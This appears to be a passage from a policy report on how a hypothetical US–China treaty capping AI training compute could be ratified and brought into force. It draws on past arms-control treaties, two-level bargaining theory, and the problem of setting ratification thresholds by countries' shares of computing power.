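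Suppose that American and Chinese negotiators have settled everything in the Training Limits Treaty except the cap. China has fewer advanced chips, so it wants a low cap that its own companies can reach, and its leaders would approve anything up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. American companies want a high cap so they can use their larger stock of chips. A bare majority of senators would accept a cap of 1 × 10²⁵ or more, but the treaty needs 67 votes, which it gets only at 2 × 10²⁵ or more. The two countries can therefore agree on any cap between 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵.

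The need for 67 votes helps American negotiators here because they can truthfully say that the Senate would reject any lower cap. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American secretary of state warned Panama several times that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty. But if companies persuade a few senators to hold out for a cap of 4 × 10²⁵, no cap can pass in both countries, even if both presidents want one.

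Negotiators can sometimes widen the overlap by adding another issue to the negotiations. If the United States also agreed to sell China more chips, China might accept a cap of 5 × 10²⁵, and American chipmakers would have a reason to lobby for the treaty. Putnam describes such a bargain at the Bonn economic summit of 1978. Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies, and the United States promised to free its oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding, and the deal helped that minority win. The governments carried out nearly everything they had promised.

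Putnam also distinguishes a government that breaks a promise for its own advantage from one that cannot get its promise approved at home. He calls the second case "involuntary defection". Fearon's model in the previous section treats each state as a single decision-maker, so it covers only deliberate cheating. Inspections can deter that kind of cheating but don't help a government that lacks the votes in its legislature. Other governments may struggle to tell the two cases apart, because a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature.

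Some signed treaties go unratified because negotiators misjudge the votes at home. Putnam notes that negotiators who knew exactly what would pass would never propose a text that was going to fail. Other treaties lose the votes they need when the government changes. A few leaders sign without expecting ratification. President Clinton authorised the signature of the International Criminal Court's statute in his last weeks in office and recommended that his successor not send it to the Senate until American concerns had been met.

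### Does the design of a treaty matter?

If badly designed treaties were the ones that states failed to ratify, better drafting could solve the problem. Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, in *Signed but Not Sealed*, tested this idea at the same research sprint as Wan and colleagues, with the same Uppsala database of 128 arms agreements. They looked for a relationship between the ratification gap, the share of signatories that have not ratified, and several features of the agreements:

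- how intrusive the verification is, measured by the number of verification mechanisms
- whether the agreement has procedures for compliance and disputes
- whether it is between two states or many

None of these features had a statistically significant relationship with the gap. Agreements with more verification had slightly smaller gaps, and the researchers suggest that credible checks may reassure governments. But the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance, so it gives little reason to expect that adding inspections would lead more states to ratify. It is some evidence against the fear that inspections drive states away.

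Most of the large gaps are in a few agreements. The study gives its own figures and, for two of the treaties, more recent UN figures. The percentages in the last column are calculated from these figures.

| Agreement | Gap in the Uppsala data | Gap in UN records |
|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal | 100% | Not applicable |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 28% | 22% (21 of 95 signatories) |
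| Outer Space Treaty | 27% | Not given |
| Arms Trade Treaty | 25% (33 states) | 17% (25 of 143 signatories) |

The Iran deal does not really belong in this list, because no state was ever supposed to ratify it. Its negotiators made it a political agreement so that it would not need the US Senate's approval. The differences in the other rows also matter, because a state that is still completing its procedures counts the same as one that has decided not to ratify.

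The null result is weaker evidence than it first appears, because there were so few large gaps that little variation was left to explain. Negotiators may also remove provisions that they know their legislatures would reject, and states that strongly dislike a provision may never sign. The United States, for example, did not sign the landmine ban, so it is not counted in that treaty's ratification gap. Design could therefore affect who joins a treaty without showing up in these figures.

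Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that the cause is probably domestic politics. They base this on earlier research and individual cases, as their database does not measure domestic politics. In two of their American cases, signed treaties failed in quite different ways.

### The Senate's vote on the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear test explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty did not cover. The United States signed it in September 1996, but the Senate rejected it on 13 October 1999. Voteview's *Key Vote 106th Congress > Senate > Vote 325* records 48 senators in favour and 51 against. The treaty needed 67 votes, and senators voted mostly along party lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Rebuffs Clinton, Rejects Treaty to Ban Nuclear Testing*.

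The treaty's supporters knew they would lose and tried to stop the vote, according to International Information Programs' *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (1999). Leading Democrats and Republicans discussed postponing the vote, probably until 2001, but their talks collapsed that day. Even some opponents, such as the Republican senator John Warner, wanted to avoid a vote because of the message a rejection would send to other countries.

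Expert support and strong verification did not save the nuclear test ban treaty in the United States. According to Physics World's *US rejects nuclear test ban treaty* (1999), 32 Nobel laureates in physics and the directors of the three American weapons laboratories had argued that the country could maintain its arsenal without testing. The treaty also provided for extensive monitoring and on-site inspections, and the Arms Control Association's *What Went Wrong* criticized the United States for giving up those benefits by rejecting it.

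Putnam's theory suggests that the treaty was easy to reject partly because people at home are more willing to vote down an agreement when they would lose little without it. The United States had not tested a nuclear weapon since 1992, and President Clinton promised after the vote to continue his moratorium, according to *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999). Senators could therefore vote no without expecting American tests to resume. Their votes on an AI treaty would depend on which danger they feared more. A senator worried about losing control of AI would see a great risk in having no agreement, while one worried mainly about China might see a great risk in accepting it.

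After the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, the treaty went back to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, and a later Senate could still approve it. The Obama administration announced a campaign to win over senators and the public. Spring (2011), in *U.S. Should Reject Ratification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, then argued that the 1999 vote should have ended the matter. The Senate has not voted on the treaty again.

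### The reversal on the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty failed in the United States without a Senate vote. It requires states to control their exports of conventional weapons and forbids them to sell weapons that they know would be used for genocide or war crimes. Secretary of State John Kerry signed it in September 2013, but President Obama did not send it to the Senate until 9 December 2016, a month after Donald Trump won the election. The Foreign Relations Committee took no action on it.

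On 26 April 2019 Trump told the annual meeting of the National Rifle Association that the United States was taking back its signature of the Arms Trade Treaty. He asked the Senate to return the treaty. On 18 July, before the Senate had done so, his administration informed the UN by letter that the United States did not intend to become a party and therefore had no legal obligations from its signature. No president had previously "unsigned" a treaty that was still before the Senate (Galbraith, 2019, *President Trump "Unsigns" Arms Trade Treaty After Requesting Its Return*). President George W. Bush had sent a similar letter about the International Criminal Court in 2002, but the Senate had never received the court's founding treaty.

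Ratifying the Arms Trade Treaty would have required no change in American law or procedures, according to Thomas Countryman, who led the American negotiators (Arms Control Association, 2019). A consultant to the talks recalled in Stimson Center's *Trump’s decision to leave a global arms treaty* that the negotiators had fought over every word to protect American interests. The White House nevertheless presented the treaty as a threat to Americans' right to own guns. The NRA had fiercely opposed it and spent $30.3 million supporting Trump in 2016, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Trump pulling U.S. out of U.N. arms*.

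The administration also argued that the Arms Trade Treaty could not achieve its purpose while Russia and China, both major arms exporters, remained outside it. China joined in 2020, after Trump's reversal, but the United States did not return. Opponents of an AI treaty could make the same argument about any important country that had not joined.

The six years between signature and reversal probably damaged the treaty as much as the opposition did. Obama might also have failed to win 67 Senate votes in 2013, but waiting left the decision to a successor who had no commitment to the treaty. A government that signs an AI treaty late in its term would take the same risk.

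### American and Chinese approval

The United States can make binding international agreements without going through the Senate's treaty procedure. These are called executive agreements, and they make up more than 90% of its international agreements, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023). The table compares the routes an AI agreement might take.

| Route | Approval needed | Earlier example | Could it carry a binding cap? |
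|---|---|---|---|
| American treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present, then the president | Chemical Weapons Convention | Yes; the usual route for arms limits |
| American agreement approved by statute | Both houses of Congress and the president | SALT I interim agreement, 1972 | Yes, though the Senate might object |
| American executive agreement by the president alone | The president | Vietnam peace agreement, 1973 | Doubtful without new legislation |
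| American political commitment | The president | Iran nuclear deal | No |
| Chinese treaty | Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, then the president | Major treaties generally | Yes |

**A Senate treaty** is the safest route legally but the hardest politically, since 34 senators can block it and fewer can delay it. Galbraith recounts that the Senate approved no tax treaties for nearly a decade before 2019, largely because Senator Rand Paul objected to provisions on sharing taxpayers' information. The Senate can also attach conditions to its consent, which the president must accept to ratify the treaty. *The Ratification Premium* argues that even presidents with a reputation for being soft on foreign rivals can win approval through deals with other political leaders. For an AI treaty, such a deal might include more money for military AI, which could weaken the treaty.

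Congress can approve an agreement by statute, which takes only a majority in each house, although most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. It approved the North American Free Trade Agreement this way. There is also a precedent in arms control, the SALT I interim agreement, which limited American and Soviet missiles for five years. But when the Senate approved treaties in 1991 and 1997, it declared that it would consider militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons only as treaties. A cap on training civilian AI models might not count as such a limit, but a cap that covered military models probably would.

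If the United States joined an AI agreement by statute, Congress could approve the agreement and make companies obey the cap in one bill. With a treaty, the Senate would have to approve it first, and then both houses would probably have to pass a law that bound companies to the cap. Congress could also promise in advance to vote quickly on the bill. After failing to carry out part of an earlier trade deal, Congress passed a law in 1974 that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future ones, as Putnam describes. The same law set up committees through which companies could advise the negotiators.

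A US president can make some binding agreements alone, under his own constitutional powers, but those powers are a poor fit for a limit on AI. Federal law generally forbids commitments to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or legislation. Even if that rule did not cover a cap on civilian models, the president could not impose the cap on companies without legal authority from Congress. This route is better suited to an incident channel like the one the United States and China announced in September 2026.

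None of the American routes guarantees that an agreement will last. The Senate approved the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, but President Bush withdrew from it three decades later. Congress can also override a treaty in domestic law, which leaves the United States in breach of its obligation, according to the American Society of International Law's *International Agreements and U.S. Law*. Writing a cap into a statute would offer some protection, because a president who left the agreement could not repeal the statute alone. But the cap would lapse if Congress had made the statute expire with the agreement.

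The legal scholar Julian Nyarko found that treaties last longer than agreements approved by statute and took this as a sign that treaties are more serious commitments, according to Cambridge University Press' *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, objects that he did not account for how long governments meant each agreement to last. She examined 76 agreements involving the United States and found that executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a planned end date. New agreements with updated terms replaced many of these executive agreements, such as a series of food deals with Taiwan.

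Koremenos's objection is convincing. In the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, exporting countries accepted quotas partly because they could renegotiate them when the agreement expired. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in 1962 to 30.8% in 1983, yet cooperation continued. A short-term agreement on AI could likewise be serious, although every renewal would give opponents another chance to stop it.

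China approves treaties without a comparable public contest. Under rules issued in 2022, officials must report treaties that affect vital national interests to the Communist Party's Central Committee before concluding them, according to the State Council, China's cabinet. Ten types of treaty then go to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature's permanent body. If it approves a treaty, the president ratifies it, according to the Organization for the Study of Treaty Law. The State Council can approve less important agreements. A cap on AI training would almost certainly go to both the Party leadership and the Standing Committee.

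Article 19 of China's *Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties* requires the same procedure for leaving a treaty as for joining it, which formally makes a Chinese ratification harder to reverse than an American one. But the Party leadership dominates every step, so a treaty lasts as long as the leaders think it serves them. They are less likely than an American administration to lose office soon after signing.

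Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic approval a government needs, including that of an army or a ministry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think that Chinese delays come mainly from strategic calculation and bargaining between the foreign ministry, the military and other agencies. China signed the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 but has never ratified it, and there has been no public vote from which outsiders could learn why. American negotiators can estimate how senators will vote, but they would have to guess what the Chinese military might accept.

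### What AI companies add

Gun owners' groups helped to defeat a treaty that would hardly have affected their members, but a cap on AI training would directly restrict some of the richest companies in the world. Putnam expects those with the most at stake to have special influence over ratification when an agreement burdens a small group. Everyone would benefit from avoiding a catastrophe, but few voters would follow the treaty's details as closely as the companies' lobbyists.

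The companies don't all have the same interests. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly called for international cooperation, and a company that has fallen behind might welcome a cap that holds back the leader. But a company's stated support may not last once a rule becomes costly. An assessment cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that AI companies' average compliance with their voluntary commitments to the White House was only 53%.

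Putnam argues that divisions at home can make an agreement easier to reach. In his example, 45% of voters would accept deal A but not deal B, 45% would accept B but not A, and 10% would accept either. Either deal can then win 55%, so negotiators have a choice. Suppose A is a cap on training and B is a licensing system for AI companies. Either could pass by simple majority, but neither would get the two-thirds that a treaty needs in the Senate. A divided industry might therefore help an agreement pass both houses as a statute, but leave it short of votes as a treaty.

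Unlike armies, companies can also move abroad. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that European rules may be pushing companies away, citing as evidence that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of companies asked for a delay to the AI Act in 2025. Neither example involves relocation, since Meta kept a product from European customers and the other companies were lobbying. The researchers say only that strict rules might drive companies abroad.

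Moving a very large training run abroad would be slow, because the company would first need a suitable data centre there. A country could also forbid its companies to exceed the cap anywhere in the world, although researchers could still leave to join a foreign company. But a company may benefit just from being able to move, because legislators who believe that jobs and investment will go to countries outside the treaty have a reason to wait until those countries ratify. Legislators elsewhere can reason in the same way, so the treaty could remain unratified even in countries whose governments sincerely wanted it.

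## Which states must ratify before an AI treaty takes effect?

Legislators who fear losing companies to other countries may ratify an AI treaty more readily if it will not bind them until their rivals have ratified too. Negotiators can reassure them by making those rivals' ratification a condition for entry into force, but any state whose ratification is required can then hold up the treaty for everyone else. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the nuclear test ban talks, argues that the treaty's negotiators got this balance badly wrong.

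### Four kinds of threshold

The simplest threshold is a set number of ratifications from any states. This is relatively easy to reach because no single government is essential, but the treaty may take effect without the states that matter most. Requiring ratification by a list of named states ensures that those states take part, but any one of them can keep the treaty from taking effect. A third method is to require ratification by states that together account for a given share of the activity the treaty regulates, such as emissions. Most of the treaties in the table combine these methods.

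| Treaty | Threshold | Opened for signature | In force | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Britain, the Soviet Union, the United States and 40 others | July 1968 | March 1970 | 1 year 8 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 22 states, including the same three | April 1972 | March 1975 | 2 years 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | 11 parties with two-thirds of 1986 consumption of the regulated chemicals | September 1987 | January 1989 | 1 year 3 months |
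| Chemical Weapons Convention | 65 states | January 1993 | April 1997 | 4 years 3 months |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | September 1996 | Not in force | 30 years so far |
| Kyoto Protocol (climate) | 55 parties, including industrialised countries with 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions | March 1998 | February 2005 | 6 years 11 months |
| Paris Agreement (climate) | 55 parties with 55% of global greenhouse gas emissions | April 2016 | November 2016 | 6 months |
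| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 50 states | September 2017 | January 2021 | 3 years 4 months |

The kind of threshold does not by itself explain how long a treaty takes to enter into force. Kyoto and Paris had similar rules, yet Kyoto took almost seven years and Paris about six months. The United States, which produced roughly 36% of the industrialised countries' 1990 emissions, announced in 2001 that it would not ratify Kyoto. The remaining countries had about 64%, so Russia, with 17%, could block the protocol alone. It ratified in November 2004, six months after the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. The Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, which made ratification much easier, and the United States and China joined on the same day.

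A treaty can also meet its ratification threshold without achieving its purpose. The nuclear ban treaty of 2017 needed 50 ratifications and got them, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined. Its growth has also slowed, and about three and a half years after opening for signature it fell behind the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

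Negotiators sometimes require ratification by particular states or groups as well as a minimum number of ratifications. Diallo (2014), in *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds*, sorted 74 multilateral treaties by whether they had this additional requirement. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties did, far fewer than she had expected. She argues that states insist on tougher thresholds when others could enjoy the benefits without sharing the burden. This was an undergraduate paper with a small sample, but its reasoning applies well to a cap on AI training, which would burden each party and protect everybody.

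### How the test ban came to need 44 states

The Conference on Disarmament began negotiating the test ban in January 1994. Johnson, who reported on the talks from Geneva and had earlier campaigned for a ban with Greenpeace, recalls that delegates and campaigners largely ignored the entry-into-force clause until the last months. In earlier negotiations, including those on chemical weapons, that clause had been settled easily at the end.

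Governments proposed very different thresholds. Japan suggested 30 ratifications and Australia 60. Sweden proposed 40, including the five nuclear powers recognised under the NPT, and the United States also regarded those five as the minimum. Britain, China, Russia and initially France wanted to require India, Israel and Pakistan as well, because these were the nuclear-capable states outside the NPT. Michael Weston, the British ambassador, argued that a simple count would not guarantee that any of the countries that mattered would take part.

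Few delegations wanted to name the eight openly. Egypt and other Arab states feared that a clause naming Israel alongside the recognised nuclear powers would legitimise its nuclear status, and Israel preferred to be one name among more than forty. Diplomats therefore looked for a neutral criterion that would include all eight. They considered membership of the Conference and possession of a nuclear reactor. In his draft of 28 May 1996, Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch chairman, instead listed the 37 states due to host certain monitoring facilities. He later said he had meant the list as a placeholder. But Russia declared the clause final, China and Pakistan endorsed it, and he could not easily withdraw it.

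India had first called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, but by 1996 it was under domestic pressure to keep open the option of building nuclear weapons. That January it proposed that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty should take effect only after all parties had committed to eliminating nuclear weapons within ten years. It argued that a ban would otherwise preserve the advantage of countries that had already finished their tests. On 20 June its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Conference on Disarmament that India could not subscribe to the treaty in its existing form and would accept no wording that affected its "sovereign right to decide" whether to join. Six days later India withdrew its stations from the treaty's monitoring system.

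Ramaker had by then proposed a plan, dated 20 June, that would let the treaty take effect after five years without all the listed states, provided that 75 states had ratified. Any of these states could first demand a conference, where a two-thirds majority could decide to go ahead. A state that disagreed could postpone its own obligations until the remaining listed states joined. India, Israel, Japan and the United States showed interest, but Britain, China, Pakistan and Russia rejected the plan. Johnson thinks a similar plan might have worked if Ramaker had put it in his May draft.

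At a late meeting on 26 June, Weston reportedly said that India was "wriggling on the end of a hook", and Ghose replied that India was no longer a colony. President Clinton then raised the issue with Prime Minister John Major at a summit in Lyon. The British government told Weston to be more flexible, but by then it was too late to change the text.

Ramaker's text of 28 June replaced the monitoring list with a list of 44 members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. It included the eight, but also countries such as Peru and Zaire that had only research reactors. The treaty takes effect 180 days after the last of the 44 ratifies. If they have not all ratified three years after the treaty opens for signature, the states that have ratified can hold a conference on speeding up the process, but they cannot waive the requirement. The fourteenth of these conferences took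 place in September 2025 (Bjertén, 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*).

India objected that the clause was unprecedented in multilateral practice, according to UNODA's *History of the Treaty*. In August, Ghose told the Conference that a few countries had designed the clause to impose obligations on India (United Nations, 1996). Her legal point was weak, since the clause could not bind India without its consent, and Ramaker stated for the record that every state remained free to stay out. But India had reason to expect that other governments would blame it for holding up the ban.

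The strict clause required India to ratify, though India had already said it would refuse. British officials apparently expected the clause to reassure Pakistan, whose signature would leave India isolated until it gave in. Russia's insistence on the clause may have been partly a bluff. A former American official told Johnson that Russia had privately suggested a treaty among the five recognised powers if the Conference failed to finish in time. If that recollection is right, Russia could have accepted a treaty that didn't depend on India.

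India blocked consensus on the draft treaty in August and then blocked the committee's report, even though the report did not contain the draft. On 22 August, in a speech thanking his colleagues, Belgium's ambassador unexpectedly asked the Conference to issue the draft as an official document. The president recorded the decision before anyone objected. Australia then took the document to the UN General Assembly, where states vote. Australia's resolution had 127 co-sponsors, more than two-thirds of the members, which left India no prospect of amending the treaty. The Assembly adopted the text on 10 September by 158 votes to 3 (India, Bhutan and Libya), with 5 abstentions.

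Taking the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty to the UN General Assembly in New York got around India's veto over the text, but the treaty still could not take effect without India's ratification. Pakistan voted for the resolution adopting the treaty, then declined to sign until its regional situation changed, which diplomats took to mean until India signed. Both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

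Thirty-five of the 44 required states have ratified, according to a conference declaration published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The other nine, as The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports, are:

- China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States, which have signed but not ratified
- India, North Korea and Pakistan, which have not signed
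- Russia, which had ratified but revoked its ratification in 2023

Tonga's ratification in the summer of 2026 brought the total to 179, but Tonga is not on the list of states that must ratify. Russia withdrew its ratification, which shows that a treaty can lose ratifications before it takes effect.

Even a short list of required states would have kept the nuclear test-ban treaty out of force. China, Russia and the United States are not among the ratifying states today, so requiring only the five recognised nuclear powers would have been enough to block it. The more moderate Swedish rule would have failed for the same reason. A simple count of 60 or 65 ratifications would have brought the treaty into force years ago, since 148 states had ratified by the end of 2008. India itself proposed a count of 65 in August 1996, when it seemed to have dropped its demand for a disarmament timetable.

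The test ban has still had some influence. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation responsible for it, counts fewer than 12 nuclear tests in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. It is hard to tell how much of that restraint comes from the treaty, because several countries had stopped testing before it opened for signature. In late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing.

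### A deadline for the Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention did not require any particular state to ratify before it took effect, and the United States ratified it before the date that other countries' ratifications had set. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the 65th state to ratify, which set the Convention to take effect 180 days later, on 29 April 1997. Neither the United States nor Russia, the only two countries that openly possessed chemical weapons, had ratified when Hungary did, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Chemical Weapons Convention to enter into force in April 1997* (1996). *From Trigger Point to Entry into Force*, an article from that autumn, predicted that neither would be among the first 65 states to ratify but that both would probably join before the Convention took effect.

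Opponents in the Senate could keep the United States out of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but they could no longer stop it. Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Ratification* explains that the country had to ratify before 29 April to be sure of a strong role in early work to implement the Convention. The Clinton administration warned senators that Americans would otherwise lose important posts and a say in decisions. The Convention also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, so American chemical companies had a commercial reason to support ratification.

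The Senate approved the Convention on 24 April by 74 votes to 26. Clinton deposited the ratification the next day, four days before the deadline, and the United States became an original party (Leklem, *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*). Russia ratified that November.

The low threshold was only one reason for this success. The United States had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, so joining required it to give up relatively little. The deadline mattered because the United States would lose by delaying further. Senators who rejected the test ban treaty in 1999 faced no such deadline, since that treaty could not take effect without US ratification.

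An AI treaty could create the same pressure only if countries lost something by staying out. If thirty countries brought a training cap into force without the United States, American companies could still train larger models while competitors in those countries could not, so the treaty might even make ratification less attractive to senators. The members would need something to withhold from countries that stayed out, such as trade in chipmaking equipment or a vote on future changes to the cap.

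### The minimum-participation game

The economist Scott Barrett has used game theory to study why countries free-ride on environmental treaties, benefiting from others' efforts without contributing. A simple game of this kind shows how a ratification threshold can change states' incentives. In it, ten identical states are considering a treaty. Each state that complies bears a burden of 10 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 3.

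If all ten states comply, each receives 30 and gives up 10, for a net gain of 20. But a state's own compliance adds only 3 to its benefit, so it is better off by 7 if it doesn't comply, whatever the others do. Without a threshold, no state complies and they all gain nothing.

Now suppose the treaty takes effect only when *m* states have ratified. If *m* − 1 states have already done so, the next one decides whether the treaty takes effect. It gains 3*m* − 10 by ratifying and nothing by refusing, so ratifying is worthwhile when *m* is at least 4. Once *m* states are in, any further state would lose 7 by joining, so membership stops at *m*.

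| Threshold | Gain for each member | Gain for each outsider | Total gain for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 80 |
| 6 | 8 | 18 | 120 |
| 8 | 14 | 24 | 160 |
| 10 | 20 | No outsiders | 200 |

With a threshold of 4, an outsider gains six times as much as a member, so every state would rather let others join. If the threshold is 10, a state that refuses to join stops the treaty from taking effect and gains nothing. This is a good argument for a high threshold, and it has some experimental support. *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015) predicts that players who vote on the threshold will choose an efficient one and that a group of that size will then form. In the experiments, letting players set a threshold was highly effective.

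Real states differ, however. *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries* finds that free riding can return if one country exploits its bargaining power in negotiations over the threshold. A powerful country might, for instance, hold out for a threshold low enough for the others to reach without it.

The game also assumes that any government that wants to ratify will manage to do so. Suppose instead that each of the ten has a 95% chance of ratifying, independently of the others. The probability that all ten ratify is then 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, and the probability that at least eight do is 0.99. If a treaty requires 44 states to ratify, as the test ban does, the probability that all of them do is only 0.10 with the same 95% chance for each.

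A threshold of 8 therefore looks much safer than a threshold of 10, provided that states don't treat the two spare places as permission to free-ride. If all ten states try to ratify, the average state can expect to gain 18.8 with a threshold of 8, compared with 12.0 when all ten are required. If two states deliberately stay out under the lower threshold, the other eight must all succeed, which has a probability of 0.66. The average expected gain then falls to 10.6, less than the 12.0 expected under the stricter rule. Trade restrictions on outsiders, like those in the chemical weapons treaty, can discourage free-riding.

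Ratifications are rarely independent. Pakistan was waiting for India to join the test ban, so the chance that both would join could not be calculated by multiplying two separate chances. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to address uncertainty about whether others will cooperate. A rule that requires both the United States and China to ratify removes much of that uncertainty, since either can ratify first without the risk of being bound alone.

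### Requiring a share of the world's computing power

Since two countries dominate AI, negotiators might base the threshold for entry into force on ratifying states' share of computing power instead of the number of states, much as the Montreal Protocol counted consumption of the chemicals it controlled. Computing power seems well suited to this. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) cites earlier research that describes it as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it depends on physical hardware from a concentrated supply chain.

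*AI race needs a brake pedal*, an opinion piece in The Korea Times, puts the United States at roughly 75% of global AI computing capacity, China at 15% and the European Union at about 5%. It gives no source, but a slide in MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) credits a nearly identical split to the research organisation Epoch AI and the US Federal Reserve. The US and Chinese figures match the 2025 estimates in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which measured the performance of only the supercomputers in its own dataset, not every chip in the world.

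If a treaty took effect once states with two-thirds of the world's computing power had ratified it, the United States could meet that threshold alone. A treaty designed to restrain both leading powers could then enter into force without China. China has 15% of the computing power, so its ratification would be essential only if the threshold were above 85%.

The newer figures make this harder. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an October 2026 estimate, based partly on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

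| | Reported split | October 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 75% | 72% |
| China | 15% | About 10% |
| All other countries | 10% | About 18% |
| The United States is essential if the threshold is above | 25% | 28% |
| China is essential if the threshold is above | 85% | 90% |
| The United States and China together | 90% | 82% |

If negotiators set the threshold at 86% based on the first column, but the second column turned out to be correct, the other countries could bring the treaty into force without China. Raising the threshold to 91% would make China essential again. But the two powers together would then fall 9 points short, and any group of other countries with 10% of the world's computing power could block the treaty. Whatever the data, a threshold that makes a country with a small share essential also gives a veto to every group of countries with an equal share.

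They would also have to decide which country each chip counts toward. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers do not own the chips they train on. If an American company owned a data centre in Malaysia and rented it to a Chinese developer, the chips could count toward the share of any of the three countries. Location is probably the best basis for the Training Limits Treaty, since each party has to register the chips on its own territory.

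Hidden chips could also change the result. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Official trade records are also inconsistent. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as a lower bound.

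If an official count gave China 10% but missed a third of its chips, its real share would be about 14%. The treaty would then need China's ratification at any threshold above about 86%, rather than 90%. To correct the count, China would have to disclose chips it had obtained in breach of American export controls. Other governments might exaggerate their computing power to gain a veto. The treaty's inspectors could not settle these disputes, because they would not start work until the treaty was in force.

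Countries' shares of computing power may also change while governments are ratifying. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Three more years at that rate would multiply it by about 16, and most of the chips in use would have been sold after the treaty's figures were set. The Montreal and Kyoto negotiators avoided later arguments by choosing a fixed base year, but emissions and chemical production don't usually grow this fast.

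It is also unclear whether China's share will rise or fall. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes it will rise from around 11% to around 15% by 2031. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips.

Measuring chip production instead would create a different problem. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Taiwan is not a member of the UN, and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it probably could not ratify the treaty.

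### Naming the two leading powers

A simpler rule is to name the United States and China and require a set number of other states to ratify, as the Training Limits Treaty does. Nobody would have to measure chips before the treaty took effect, and only the two countries the cap depends on would have a veto. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had the same structure and entered into force in under two years, although China and France did not join until 1992.

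If the United States and China each had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, a treaty that required both would have a 90% chance of taking effect. Requiring eight more named countries, each with the same chance of ratifying, would lower this to 60%. Requiring any eight of ten other important AI countries instead would lower it only to 89%. Negotiators who want broad participation should therefore allow for a few refusals. But 95% is far too optimistic for the United States and China. If each had a 50% chance, both would ratify with a probability of only 25%, and requiring other states as well could not raise the treaty's chance above that.

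A named country may also object as India did, so negotiators should get both governments to agree to the clause before it appears in a draft. They should do this early because Ramaker's placeholder became almost impossible to remove once a few states had endorsed it.

Either power could still keep the treaty from taking effect, as holdouts have done with the test ban. Ramaker's rejected plan suggests a safeguard. If one of the two had not ratified after two or three years, the states that had ratified could vote to bring the treaty into force, and any of them that disagreed could postpone their own obligations. As under Tlatelolco's waiver, willing members could go ahead without binding the others, and a government that withheld ratification would know it could no longer stop them.

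## What can operate before a treaty is in force?

An AI treaty would probably take a year or more to enter into force after signature, even if only the United States and China could delay it by not ratifying. The Non-Proliferation Treaty named only three countries that had to ratify it, and it still took twenty months. A developer can complete a large training run in a few months, so companies that expected a cap would have time to train another model and to buy chips before registration became mandatory.

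They would also have a strong motive. Suppose governments sign the Training Limits Treaty in January 2028 and it takes effect in September 2029. A company that finishes a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in August 2029 would break no rule. From September, its competitors could use at most a hundredth as much compute to train a new model. The company could then stay ahead for years, until better algorithms let smaller runs produce a model as good as the one it trained in August.

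### Rushes before earlier limits

The closest precedents come from nuclear testing. In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests from the end of October. The United States carried out 37 tests in Nevada in the seven weeks before the suspension, some of them very small, and the Soviet Union also tested repeatedly that autumn.

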